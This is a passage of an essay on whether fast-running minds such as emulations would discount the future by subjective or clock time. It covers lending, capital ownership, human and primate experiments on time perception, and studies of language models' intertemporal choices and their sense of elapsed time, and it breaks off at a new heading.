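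Interest rates don't automatically rise in step with the speed of minds because, as Hanson argues, running workers faster shouldn't raise growth by much. His growth estimate rests mainly on how long factories take to duplicate their own mass, and on a historical pattern in which each era of the economy grew much faster than the one before. In an em economy, factories could produce workers as quickly as machines, so a shortage of people would no longer hold growth back.

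Econlib (2016) published the objection that Hanson's estimate of monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that he definitely lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. A reader there joked that output could triple every day if ems bought one another's poetry and statisticians counted it. The point matters to a human saver, who needs growth in things she can buy.

### Lending between speeds

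If a human and an em both discount at 3 percent per subjective year, both gain when the human lends to the em at any interest rate between 3 percent and 3,000 percent a year. The human earns more than enough to make up for waiting, and the em gets money now in exchange for a repayment it barely cares about. A participant in the cryonics discussion concluded that people who run fast will probably be in debt to people who run slowly. He thought this would be fine, because the fast would earn more and could afford the payments. He also thought that physical humans, who couldn't compete intellectually, would survive by collecting interest.

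Another participant doubted that such loans would happen, because a much slower lender can't keep track of who is worth lending to and a much faster borrower won't have the patience for slow deliberation. For example, if a human loan officer takes a week to approve an application, an applicant at s = 1,000 lives 19 years while waiting. The participant suggested that layers of lenders might pass money between speed zones. Hanson expects em speeds to cluster about a factor of eight apart, so four steps up from human speed would be enough to pass s = 1,000. Each lender's borrowers would live about eight days for each day the lender lives.

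Collecting a debt could be harder than assessing the borrower. A fast em that discounts at 3 percent per subjective year would promise almost any sum due a clock year from now and care little about a penalty due then, so its willingness to sign is no evidence that it will repay. A careful lender would ask for hardware as security or lend for a few hours at a time, since nine hours is a long loan to the borrower. Hanson expects ems to be financially liable as clans (all the copies of one original person), so other copies could have to repay a debt after the borrower had retired.

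In another discussion of Hanson's ideas, someone raised a political version of this worry, asking how human investors would cash out if the ems decided not to honour their compound interest. The reply was that young people could rob today's retirees but don't, and the right-handed majority doesn't rob the left-handed, because these groups aren't real political coalitions. But at s = 1,000, a human who invests for two weeks needs the borrowers to keep a promise for 38 subjective years. One who invests for a year needs them to keep it for a thousand, which few human institutions have done.

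### Who ends up with the capital

If the loans hold up, they change who owns capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved Ramsey's conjecture that when households differ in patience, the most patient household eventually owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Under the saving rule, the most patient household keeps saving as long as the interest rate is above its discount rate, which adds to the stock of capital and lowers the interest rate. The interest rate settles at that household's discount rate. At that rate, all the others want to spend more than they earn, so they run their savings down to nothing.

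Interest accrues in wall-clock time, so patience here is measured by the discount rate per wall-clock year. Among minds with the same ρ per subjective year, the slowest would therefore end up owning the capital, and the paused minds that cost least to maintain would do best of all. This shift in ownership leads again to Cowen's cap.

Becker's households live forever, never change their discount rates, face no taxes or unexpected losses and can't borrow against future wages. Capital in his model also has diminishing returns. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect advanced AI to weaken those diminishing returns. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so saving by the rich has historically lowered interest rates and raised wages. If robots can use the hammers, saving no longer corrects inequality in this way, and nearly everything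 goes to whichever of the initially wealthiest people, or their heirs, save most and invest for the long run. Trammell and Patel note that a highly progressive tax on capital or large wealth shocks such as wars could prevent this.

Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers require to delay consumption. A saver who discounts at 3 percent by the wall clock requires 3 percent a year. One who discounts at the same rate in subjective time and runs at s = 1,000 requires 3,000 percent a year, a condition that even Hanson's economy wouldn't meet. Whether a world of fast minds satisfies Albrecht's condition might therefore depend on which clock its savers use.

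The hope that humans could live on interest paid by faster minds also assumes that the fast minds discount by subjective time. If some of them discounted at 1 percent per wall-clock year while humans discounted at 3, those fast minds would gradually become the lenders, though a difference of two percentage points a year would take about 35 years to double their wealth relative to that of humans. Hanson told MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that the em era might last only a year or two, and that humans, though unemployed, would be collectively rich throughout it. Over two years, the difference in patience would shift relative wealth by about 4 percent.

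## What experiments on humans and animals show

Whether fast minds would lend or borrow depends on whether they discount by subjective or clock time, and nobody can run a brain at a thousand times its normal speed to find out. Psychologists have instead tested whether people who feel that ten minutes have passed when a watch shows eight are less willing to wait for a reward. Biologists have measured how long animals with different bodies and lifespans will wait for food. None of these experiments changes how fast a mind runs, but they are the closest available evidence on how impatience relates to a sense of time.

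### The internal clock

Most researchers use the internal-clock model to explain how people time seconds and minutes. In this model, something in the brain emits pulses at a steady rate and the brain counts them. To judge whether 30 seconds have passed, a person compares the current count with the count she remembers for 30 seconds. If her pulses come too quickly, she reaches that count early, so she may say that 35 seconds have passed when the watch shows 30. If she tries to mark out 30 seconds herself, she stops too soon.

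Lukinova and Erlich (2021), in *Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting*, imagine Alice and Bob waiting for lunch. They are identical except that Bob's internal clock runs faster, so after ten minutes he feels that twenty have passed. Alice says her lunch was worth the wait and Bob says his wasn't. An observer with a watch would conclude that Bob discounts more steeply, although both discount at the same rate per felt minute. Bob resembles a fast mind that discounts by subjective time, except that he doesn't do any extra thinking while he waits.

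A 2008 article by Marc Wittmann and Martin Paulus popularized the hypothesis that people with a fast internal clock are more impulsive. According to this hypothesis, they overestimate how long a delay lasts, so waiting seems more burdensome and they choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Wittmann and Paulus also asked whether a clock that times seconds and minutes could affect choices about days and months.

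### How a constant rate can look hyperbolic

Human discount rates fall as the delay grows, and some psychologists think this is because of how people perceive delays. *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting* (Kim and Zauberman, 2009) cites Thaler's finding that people wanted $30 to wait three months for a $15 lottery prize and $60 to wait a year. The implied annual rates are 277 and 139 percent. Since the amount doubles once over three months and twice over a year, these people discount at a constant rate per unit of felt time if a year feels only twice as long as three months.

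Sensations of heat, sound and light also grow more slowly than the things that cause them. According to the Weber-Fechner law, a sensation grows with the logarithm of its cause. Bradford, Dolan and Galizzi (2019), in *Looking ahead*, write the same law for a delay t as

f(t) = (1/α)·ln(1 + αt),

where f(t) is how long the delay feels and α is how strongly the person compresses it. If she discounts at a constant rate ρ per unit of felt time, a reward A is worth

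V = A·exp(−ρ·f(t)) = A·(1 + αt)^(−ρ/α).

When ρ equals α, this is the hyperbolic curve A/(1 + αt). Kim and Zauberman credit Takahashi with showing something similar in 2005. Thaler's two answers fit the general formula exactly with α = 8 per year. In that fit, three months feel like 50 days, a year feels like 100, and a reward loses half its value every 50 felt days.

Under Stevens' power law, a rival to the Weber-Fechner law, felt time is proportional to tᵇ, where t is the delay. This leads to the formula that Ebert and Prelec use. It also fits Thaler's two answers exactly if b = 0.5, which means felt time grows with the square root of the delay.

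Compression can explain why people change their minds even if they discount felt time at a constant rate. With α = 8 per year, the next three months feel like 50 days, while the three months that begin a year from now add only about 9 felt days. A person might therefore agree to wait through those later months for a larger reward, then back out when they arrive because the wait now feels longer.

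In 2009 Zauberman and colleagues published the first test of whether people compress future delays. Participants marked how far away a future day seemed on a line from "very short" to "very long". In one experiment the delays ran from 3 to 36 months. As Kim and Zauberman summarise the results, felt time grew more slowly as delays lengthened. Discount rates calculated from calendar time fell with delay, but for most delays, rates calculated from felt time did not.

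When people mark how long delays feel on a line of fixed length, they may have to squeeze the long delays into the remaining space. Kim and Zauberman therefore asked 66 students about the same range of delays using a bar on a computer screen that they could lengthen without limit. The students also said how much they would want later instead of a $75 gift certificate now. Kim and Zauberman measured how long delays felt to each student overall and how quickly that feeling levelled off as delays grew. Each measure predicted how hyperbolic the student's discounting was.

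The overall perceived length of delays is the closer analogue of s, since speeding up a mind lengthens every delay. In another study, Kim and Zauberman had heterosexual men rate photographs of either lingerie models or landscapes. The men who saw the models judged all future delays to be longer but did not compress them any differently, and these longer judgments helped to explain why their discounting was more hyperbolic.

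### The same test with real money

Zauberman's participants chose between imaginary payments, but Bradford and colleagues paid some of theirs. They brought 178 people to a basement laboratory at the London School of Economics, took away their watches and phones, and had them mark on a line how far away each of six dates felt. The participants then made 108 choices between £100 now or tomorrow and a larger sum later. At the end, the researchers drew one of these choices at random and gave each participant a 5 percent chance of receiving the option they had picked, as a cheque they couldn't cash before the due date.

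| Delay | Annual discount rate by the calendar | Annual discount rate by felt time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 111% | 23% |
| 1 week | 95% | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 90% | 13% |
| 13 weeks | 77% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 63% | 12% |
| 52 weeks | 56% | 12% |

The discount rate halves as the delay grows from a day to a year when delays are measured in calendar time. When they are measured in felt time, the rates for delays of a week or more are statistically indistinguishable, but the one-day rate remains higher. Participants also discounted more when the earlier payment was today than when it was tomorrow. Bradford and colleagues therefore think that money today has an extra appeal that felt time doesn't explain.

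The drop in the overall level of the rates is harder to explain. The researchers scaled each person's marks so that one calendar day counted as one felt day, which should leave the one-day rate almost unchanged, yet it fell from 111 percent to 23 percent. Compression should raise the rates for longer delays, because it spreads the same loss of value over fewer felt days. The results must therefore depend partly on how the researchers converted marks on a line into days, and the flat pattern is better evidence for their theory than the low rates are.

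The falling rates may have other explanations. Bradford and colleagues acknowledge that estimating attitudes to risk and delay together might have removed some or most of the hyperbolic pattern without any correction for felt time. They cite experiments on Danish adults that used this method and found discount rates that were constant in calendar time. Uncertainty about hazards, as in Sozou's model, could also make rates fall with delay.

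### People whose clocks run fast

Corvi, Juergensen and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective time perception and behavioral activation system strength predict delay of gratification ability*, tested 62 students and found that those with slower internal clocks were more impulsive. Wittmann and Paulus's view implies the opposite, that people who overestimate durations should be more impatient. Students who judged time less accurately were also more impulsive.

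Lukinova and Erlich mention a possible reason for the first result. People with fast internal clocks may also think faster, and choosing a larger, later reward seems to take extra thought. This is speculation, but it is the idea in this literature closest to the case of a fast mind. If it is right, a fast thinker would be more patient. For the second result, they suggest that people who often misjudge time find the future hard to predict and so avoid delayed rewards.

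Lukinova and Erlich's own experiment was more likely to support the hypothesis that a fast internal clock makes people impatient. They had 50 students choose between 4 coins now and up to 10 coins after a delay of 3 to 64 units. In one version the units were seconds, and students who chose the larger reward had to sit and wait for it. In the other the units were days, students went about their lives during the delay, and one choice, picked at random, determined the payment. Lukinova and Erlich expected a fast internal clock to affect choices only in the version where students sat through the delay.

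Researchers measured each student's internal clock in two ways. They showed a circle for up to 64 seconds and asked how long it had been there, and they asked the student to mark out intervals of the same lengths. Most students' clocks ran slow. The two measures correlated well (0.76), but neither correlated significantly with how steeply students discounted over delays of seconds or days.

A weak effect appeared among the 26 students who did the timing tasks on the same day as one of their choice sessions. How steeply these students discounted days explained 40 percent of the variation in how steeply they discounted seconds. Adding their estimates of the circle's duration raised this to 48 percent, and students with faster clocks tended to be more impatient, as the hypothesis predicts. But the estimates were a statistically significant predictor only when the analysis also included the other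 timing measures. The other 24 students, who did the timing tasks at least a year and a half after their choices, showed no such effect.

Lukinova and Erlich also replaced the clock delays in the seconds version with each student's felt delays. If felt time caused much of the difference between the two versions, this should have raised the correlation between them. It went from 0.63 to 0.64 in one group and from 0.43 to 0.48 in the other, and neither change was significant. They conclude that time perception makes a "nominal contribution" that researchers can reasonably ignore in healthy people.

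Lukinova and Erlich's sample could have missed a modest effect. They calculated that they needed 29 students to reliably detect a correlation of 0.5 but 84 to detect one of 0.3, about the size Corvi and colleagues had reported. Earlier studies had found positive, negative and no correlations between clock speed and discounting. Lukinova and Erlich call for a larger experiment at several sites.

Their data also show a much larger effect, unrelated to differences between people's internal clocks. Some students had a higher discount coefficient per second in the seconds version than per day in the days version. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, these students discounted more than 86,400 times as steeply per unit of clock time in the seconds version. The coins in that version were worth one-eightieth as much, which may account for some of the difference. Still, human impatience seems to adjust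 to the range of delays offered. If a sped-up person's impatience did the same, her discounting might depend more on the delays she was used to than on her speed.

### Changing how long a delay seems

Comparing people whose internal clocks differ can't show that the clock causes impatience, so some researchers have tried to change the clock. *Does time perception underlie delay discounting?* describes an experiment in which 132 college students, some with ADHD, learned from a metronome that a second was about 20 percent longer or shorter than it is. They used the altered second when estimating intervals of less than a minute, but their estimates of longer intervals and their discounting didn't change.

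This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. A student who has learned the wrong length for a second but still has an accurate idea of a month has no reason to treat a reward next month differently. A change of 20 percent is also small compared with the differences in discounting between students, and tiny compared with a thousandfold speed-up.

Advice from computers may have a stronger effect. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (2026) reports on experiments led by Yuanyuan Li and published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. In the first, people imagined booking a holiday and waited twenty seconds for advice from either a human specialist or a chatbot. They then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and $35 in four weeks. Those who had waited for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30 and said the four weeks felt further away. Li's team thinks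 people associate computers with speed, and that this makes their internal clocks run faster while they wait.

Several variations support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the team told people that the chatbot took extra time to analyse data, or when the advice arrived immediately, so that there was no wait for a fast clock to make feel longer. It also disappeared when the offer named a date, such as October 17, instead of a delay of one month. A date seems to leave less room for a distorted sense of time. Strotz distinguished weighting an outcome by its date from weighting it by how far away it is, and this result suggests that the wording of an offer can switch people from one to the other.

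The chatbot's users weren't always more impatient, however. Some participants chose between food assistance that paid more each week for nine weeks and assistance that paid less each week for fifteen. An impatient person would lean towards the higher payments, but those who had waited for a computer leaned towards the fifteen weeks. They also preferred short car loans with high monthly payments, although an impatient borrower would rather pay less now and more later. Both choices make sense if the periods felt longer, because people want good things to last and debts to end. If this carries over to fast minds, one that experienced a year as very long might take money early and also hurry to pay off its debts.

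Li's team also compared customers of LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, with other American car buyers in 2022. LendingTree's customers took shorter loans. The researchers say this can't prove causation, since people who use such websites may differ from other borrowers in many ways.

### Why chimpanzees wait longer than tamarins

Species differ much more than students do in how long they will wait. *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice* (Stevens, 2014) collects results from experiments on 13 primate species. In each experiment, an animal chose between some food now and three times as much later, and the experimenters adjusted the delay until the animal was indifferent. The delays for eight of the species show the range.

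| Species | Wait for triple the food | Body mass | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 seconds | 0.4 kg | 26 years |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 seconds | 0.3 kg | 23 years |
| Rhesus macaque | 19.3 seconds | 6.6 kg | 40 years |
| Gorilla | 44.0 seconds | 145 kg | 54 years |
| Orangutan | 49.6 seconds | 54 kg | 59 years |
| Bonobo | 74.4 seconds | 37 kg | 50 years |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 76.0 seconds | 7.4 kg | 48 years |
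| Chimpanzee | 122.6 seconds | 39 kg | 59 years |

Stevens found that a combined measure of body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range (the area an animal covers in search of food) predicted waiting times, even after he allowed for how closely the species are related. Neither group size nor brain size relative to body size predicted them. There are large exceptions, such as the spider monkey, which weighs about a twentieth as much as a gorilla but waits nearly twice as long.

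If small primates also have faster minds, the subjective-time view predicts the tamarin's impatience. To explain the whole difference, a tamarin would have to experience about 15 times as much subjective time per second as a chimpanzee. That is a lot, given that Rethink Priorities estimated that this rate varies by at most a factor of a hundred across all animals.

Lifespan is another candidate, and it has the highest correlation with waiting time of the four, at 0.89. But a chimpanzee lives only 2.3 times as long as a tamarin and waits 15 times as long, so patience can't simply be proportional to lifespan. The risk of dying doesn't directly explain the waits either. A tamarin that expects to live for years has less than one chance in a million of dying in the next eight seconds, but preferring one piece of food now to three pieces then would make sense only if it had at least a two-thirds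 chance of losing the food. Thieves or rivals might take food that often in the wild, and the risk could well be greater for a small animal.

Stevens's data can't separate these explanations, because large primates also live longer and range further. The correlations among mass, brain size, lifespan and home range are all above 0.9, and with 13 species, no statistical method could reliably identify which of these traits matters. The data also include no measure of how fast each species thinks. In *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024) write that the delays animals accept in experiments appear generally unrelated to their lifespans. That is hard to reconcile with Stevens's primate data, but Villmoare and colleagues may be referring to animals in general.

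### Monkeys are more patient when they forage

The waiting times may also be a poorer measure of patience than they seem. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys two kinds of problem in the same sessions. In the standard task, a monkey looked at one of two bars to choose between a small drink soon and a larger one up to six seconds later. The monkeys' hyperbolic discount coefficients ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a drink lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

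The second task imitated feeding from a bush that is running out of berries. Each time the monkey chose to stay, it got a drink after 0.6 seconds. The first drink was 333 microlitres, and each later one was about 22 microlitres smaller than the one before. If the monkey left, it got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, and then the drinks started again at full size. With the 8-second delay and a one-second gap between trials, a monkey that wants the most juice per minute should leave after about nine drinks. A monkey that discounts steeply should stay longer, because leaving puts off the next drink.

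In the foraging task, all four monkeys left much earlier than their choices in the standard task predicted, and close to the time that would have earned them the most juice. On days when a monkey was more impatient than usual in the standard task, it did not stay longer in the foraging task, though it should have if both tasks measured a single discount rate.

Blanchard and Hayden think the standard task makes monkeys look more impatient than they are. Every trial lasted six seconds whichever drink the monkey chose, because a pause after the small early drink made up the difference. A monkey that doesn't understand the pause may think that taking the early drink also brings the next trial sooner. It would then choose the early drink to avoid delaying later trials, and an experimenter would mistake that for discounting.

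Similarly, Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015), in *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, found in two experiments that people made better choices when the options resembled foraging than when they faced the usual choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. So differences in how well each species understood the experiment may partly explain why Stevens's chimpanzees waited longer than his tamarins.

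### Impatience without a clock

Villmoare and colleagues offer an explanation of impatience that involves no sense of time. They simulated a population of 500 simple agents over 5,000 generations. Each agent had a fixed position on a line that represented time, and agents near a reward were more likely to survive and reproduce. Offspring landed close to their parents, so the population moved only through births and deaths. A near reward and a far one lay in the same direction, so the population had to move past the near one and give it up to reach the far one.

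If the far reward was twice as distant as the near one, it had to be 1.5 to 2.5 times as large for the population to reach it reliably. At three or four times the distance, it sometimes had to be 20 times as large. With no uncertainty, populations could reach rewards up to about four times as far away as the near one. When the far reward was often missing, as when thieves find an animal's stored food, the limit fell to 1.4 times the near reward's distance, however large the far reward was.

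The agents don't perceive the distance or weigh the two rewards, but their descendants behave as though they discounted the future. Villmoare and colleagues conclude that natural selection does not easily favour distant rewards, especially unreliable ones. They contrast behaviour with bodily development, which can follow a schedule for years because conditions inside a body are much more predictable than the weather. Some cicadas, for example, spend 17 years underground before they become adults.

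The model treats how far a population has to evolve as analogous to how long a monkey has to wait for juice, and the two are not obviously the same. Its penalty for distance also depends on how far offspring can land from their parents. The model leaves out whatever triggers an inherited urge to take the near reward, so it can't show which clock a copied human's urges would follow at s = 1,000.

### From human speeds to a thousand times faster

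Even if felt time controls human discounting, the experiments can't show how impatient a fast mind would be. They changed felt delays modestly, and the formulas that fit the results give very different predictions for larger changes.

Suppose that a copy of Thaler's typical respondent runs at s = 1,000 and discounts by subjective time. It might compress subjective time as the original compresses calendar time, along either a square-root or a logarithmic curve, since both match the original's answers for three months and a year. A third version doesn't compress time and discounts at 139 percent per subjective year, the rate implied by the original's one-year answer. The table shows how much weight each version gives to a reward.

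| How felt time grows | One year away, s = 1 | One clock day away, s = 1,000 | One clock week away, s = 1,000 | One clock year away, s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to subjective time | 0.25 | 0.02 | 3 in a trillion | effectively zero |
| With its square root | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1 in ten quintillion |
| With its logarithm | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

The two compressed versions discount a reward one clock day away by nearly the same amount, but for a reward one clock year away they differ by a factor of tens of quadrillions. With logarithmic compression, the fast copy would still wait a clock year for a reward about 290 times as large. With square-root compression, the reward would have to be larger than anyone could offer.

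For Thaler's ten-year delay, the logarithmic curve predicts an answer of $240 and the square-root curve about $1,200. Both are far above the actual answer of $100, so people seem to compress long delays even more than either formula predicts. No one has ever had to value a reward that was a thousand subjective years away and that they would live to collect.

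## What language models show

Language models are the easiest fast systems to question about delay, because an experimenter can ask one whether it would rather have $31 today or $85 in a week. They can write a page in seconds, but they have no human baseline from which to calculate s. It is easier to test the narrower questions of whether models discount delayed rewards at all and whether they keep track of either elapsed seconds or the tokens they process.

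### Money now or money later

In one set of experiments in *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between $1,000 now and other sums one to sixty months later. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Across the other models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The paper's interpretation is that large models place considerable weight on the future. But a good hyperbolic fit alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbola can be very steep. With α = 0.2 per day, as in the first section, a reward a year away keeps about 1 percent of its value. The analysis also left out models whose choices didn't form a consistent curve, so it covers only those that behaved as if they had a discount function.

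Two other studies measured how steeply models discount and got opposite results. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, fitted hyperbolic curves to models' choices about sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to fifty years. Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 questions, each offering a smaller sum today or a larger one after some days or months. The models' answers made them look several times more patient than people.

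The researchers then tried a second method, varying the later sum in each question until the model changed its answer or the sum reached 20 times the immediate one. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Respondent | α per day, from the questionnaire | Delay that halves a reward's value | Questions on which the model switched | Median α at the switching points |
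|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days | | |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 days | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days | not tested | not tested |

By the second method, both Qwen models were less patient than the human controls. The larger model's figure comes from only eight questions, because its answers to the other nineteen stayed the same for every delayed sum in the range.

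Asking for reasoning made the smaller model more erratic. It took $31 today over $85 in a week, mentioning inflation as one reason, and still took the $31 when the later sum was $620. When it played a heroin patient, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. Strangely, the model gave reasons for taking the $47 both times. The switch at a single dollar would not be strange by itself, since anyone with an exact threshold has one.

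Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, starting at $100,000, in ten years. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers imply an α at which the $20,000 is worth about $13,700 now and the $100,000 about $9,900, so the model should have taken the earlier payment. Instead, it took the $100,000 in 97 percent of cases. Extending a discount curve from months to ten years is risky for people too, as Thaler's respondents showed, but the mismatch means the questionnaire can't be trusted to predict what this model will choose elsewhere.

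Some apparent preferences came from the order of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, always chose the ten-year payment when it came second in the prompt, but only 23 percent of the time when it came first. Its 62 percent average therefore mostly reflects the order of the options, not a mild preference for waiting. Two larger models were steadier. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment more than 90 percent of the time in either order. GPT-5.4 responded to the amount, taking the later payment in 62.5 percent of cases when it was $100,000 and always when it was $300,000 or more. GPT-5.4 behaved roughly like an agent with a constant discount rate of 17 percent a year, which would be indifferent at $100,000 and would wait for the larger sums.

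The team then added deadlines. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and the Claude models chose the $20,000 at least 95 percent of the time, though the Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule of choosing the earlier payment for any deadline under ten years.

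### Shifting a model's patience

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions change a model's choices between earlier and later payments. They gave 12 models eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13. Each model named the first question at which it would wait for the later payment. Some prompts first told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to act as a finance minister, a person in a disaster, or someone living in Iran, the United States or Europe. If a model had a settled discount rate, these instructions might change how it played a part without revealing much about the rate.

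The discount factors the team calculated for the three extra weeks could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so instructions could shift a model's factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that maximum. GPT-4o became more impatient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model gave widely varying answers to the same question. The imagined person's location had no clear effect on any model's answers.

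The task can't show that someone is very patient. Waiting three weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 is almost the most patient answer available, but it fits any discount rate up to about 89 percent a year. So when DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini chose to wait after the prompt told them to act as an AI, they may still have been discounting steeply by ordinary standards. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that these models have internalised a future orientation for themselves. But the models may have been playing an AI as their training text describes one, just as they played a far-sighted finance minister.

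Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's patience by altering its activations directly. Activations are the numbers a network computes between reading a prompt and producing the next token. By copying activations from one run of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B into another, they found that the choice between short-term and long-term options depended mainly on the later layers. They then identified a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of answer and added it while the model ran. At the best layer, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Open-ended answers moved from dealing with emergencies towards strategy, though adding more of it damaged the writing.

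The intervention shows that something inside the model affects its choices about time, which the questionnaires alone could not establish. But the direction came from prompts about options in the near and distant future, so it concerns dates and delays the model has read about. The intervention does not show that the model has any attitude to the tokens it generates while answering.

### Tokens as a clock

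Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed what they call the Token-Time Hypothesis, that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the length and order of text how much real time has passed. They write the conversion as

T_wall = T_tok × V,

where T_tok is a number of tokens and V is the number of seconds each one takes. At V = 0.02 seconds, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Faster hardware lowers V, so V falls as the speed-up rises. A model could in principle count the tokens it has written, but it can't see V.

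The conversion works only while the model is writing. Between messages the model does nothing, and the length of a user's message doesn't indicate how long it took to enter, because the user may type slowly or paste a long document in a second. Like the woman in the freezer, a model has no sign of how long the gap was. It receives the same text whether the reply comes after a minute or a month, unless someone adds a timestamp.

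In their first test, Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to write. Some prompts also gave token counts. Others gave timestamps indicating that the longer answer had taken less time.

| Models | Text alone | With token counts | With contradictory timestamps | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (7 to 8 billion parameters) | 67–80% | 93–99% | 27–48% | 13–16% |
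| Large (70 billion or more) | 84–91% | 99.9% | 74–83% | 40–49% |
| Reasoning models | 88–92% | 100% | 98–99% | 94–99% |

When there were no timestamps, the prompt told the models that one system had written both answers at a constant speed, so they only had to compare lengths to tell which had taken longer. The results with timestamps that contradicted length are more informative. The small models often went by length even though they had the correct times, as the hypothesis would predict. The reasoning models used the timestamps, but they may have been better at following a log, which doesn't require any sense of time passing.

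The second test added a sentence saying, for example, that the user was in a big hurry. The models then usually gave shorter answers. On a set of commonsense questions, Qwen2.5 72B went from 206 tokens to 164 and stayed about 96 percent accurate. Averaged over all six models, answers were 10.6 percent shorter on those questions and 5.5 percent shorter on much harder scientific ones. This may not reflect sensitivity to time, because in ordinary English a request for a quick answer is also a request for a short one. A model could learn that without any idea of how long its answers take.

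In the third test, models moved around an eight-by-eight grid to find a bomb before it exploded. The simulation deducted time for reasoning at a fixed rate, such as five seconds for every 500 tokens, and the model received the remaining time at each step. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote less per step as time ran out. Qwen2.5 72B, whose responses were already short, hardly changed. A DeepSeek model wrote much less after its first step even in a version with no time limit, so the countdown can explain only part of its change.

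This test comes closest to the situation of a fast mind, because thinking delayed action. But the models were responding to what the prompt stated they would lose by thinking longer. An agent that didn't discount the future would also save tokens if it needed the time to reach the bomb.

### Whether models know how long they have taken

Models are not normally told the value of V. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and then timed them. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of 6.1 and GPT-4o by a factor of 3.6, though their estimates rose somewhat with the actual times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35). Two smaller open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

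One explanation is that the larger models give the time a human would need. A model can know from its training text that a person takes ten minutes to write a program, but it might generate the same 200 tokens of code in four seconds on a data-centre processor and in twenty on a home computer. The emulated person in the simulated house has the same difficulty.

The models were no better at estimating the time after finishing a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. After longer tasks with software tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 pairs chosen so that simple rules of thumb would fail. The models were right 46 to 58 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task was quicker, GPT-5 got two right, but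 the sample is small and the other three models got about half right.

These results don't contradict the first test by Wang's team. Comparing two finished answers requires only a sense of their length, but to estimate its own running time, a model needs both a token count and its speed, and it has no direct access to its speed.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to look something up again. For example, if a user asks again about a share price, the assistant should check it again after an hour but perhaps not after two seconds. The team wrote 1,864 conversations of this kind, each with three versions that differed in the time gap before the last question. They asked people whether the assistant should use its tool again or answer from what it had already found, and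 kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed.

Cheng and colleagues scored 18 models by averaging two success rates, one for cases where people wanted a new lookup and one for cases where they didn't, so that guessing gives 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55 percent. Low scores were expected because the three versions of a conversation were then identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65 percent. Most models used tools more often, whether or not people thought a new lookup was necessary. Models also used tools more in longer conversations, so Cheng and colleagues suggest that they treat the number of turns as a sign of how stale information is. If so, those models track time roughly, by counting exchanges instead of seconds.

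The models seem to fail partly because they don't use the timestamps. Qwen3 models mentioned them in fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces. A general reminder about elapsed time did almost nothing, though detailed examples helped o3 and o4-mini. Training on part of the data greatly improved the small open models the team tried, so developers can probably train models to use the wall clock this way. Newer models may also do better than those in the study.

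### Familiar with human time

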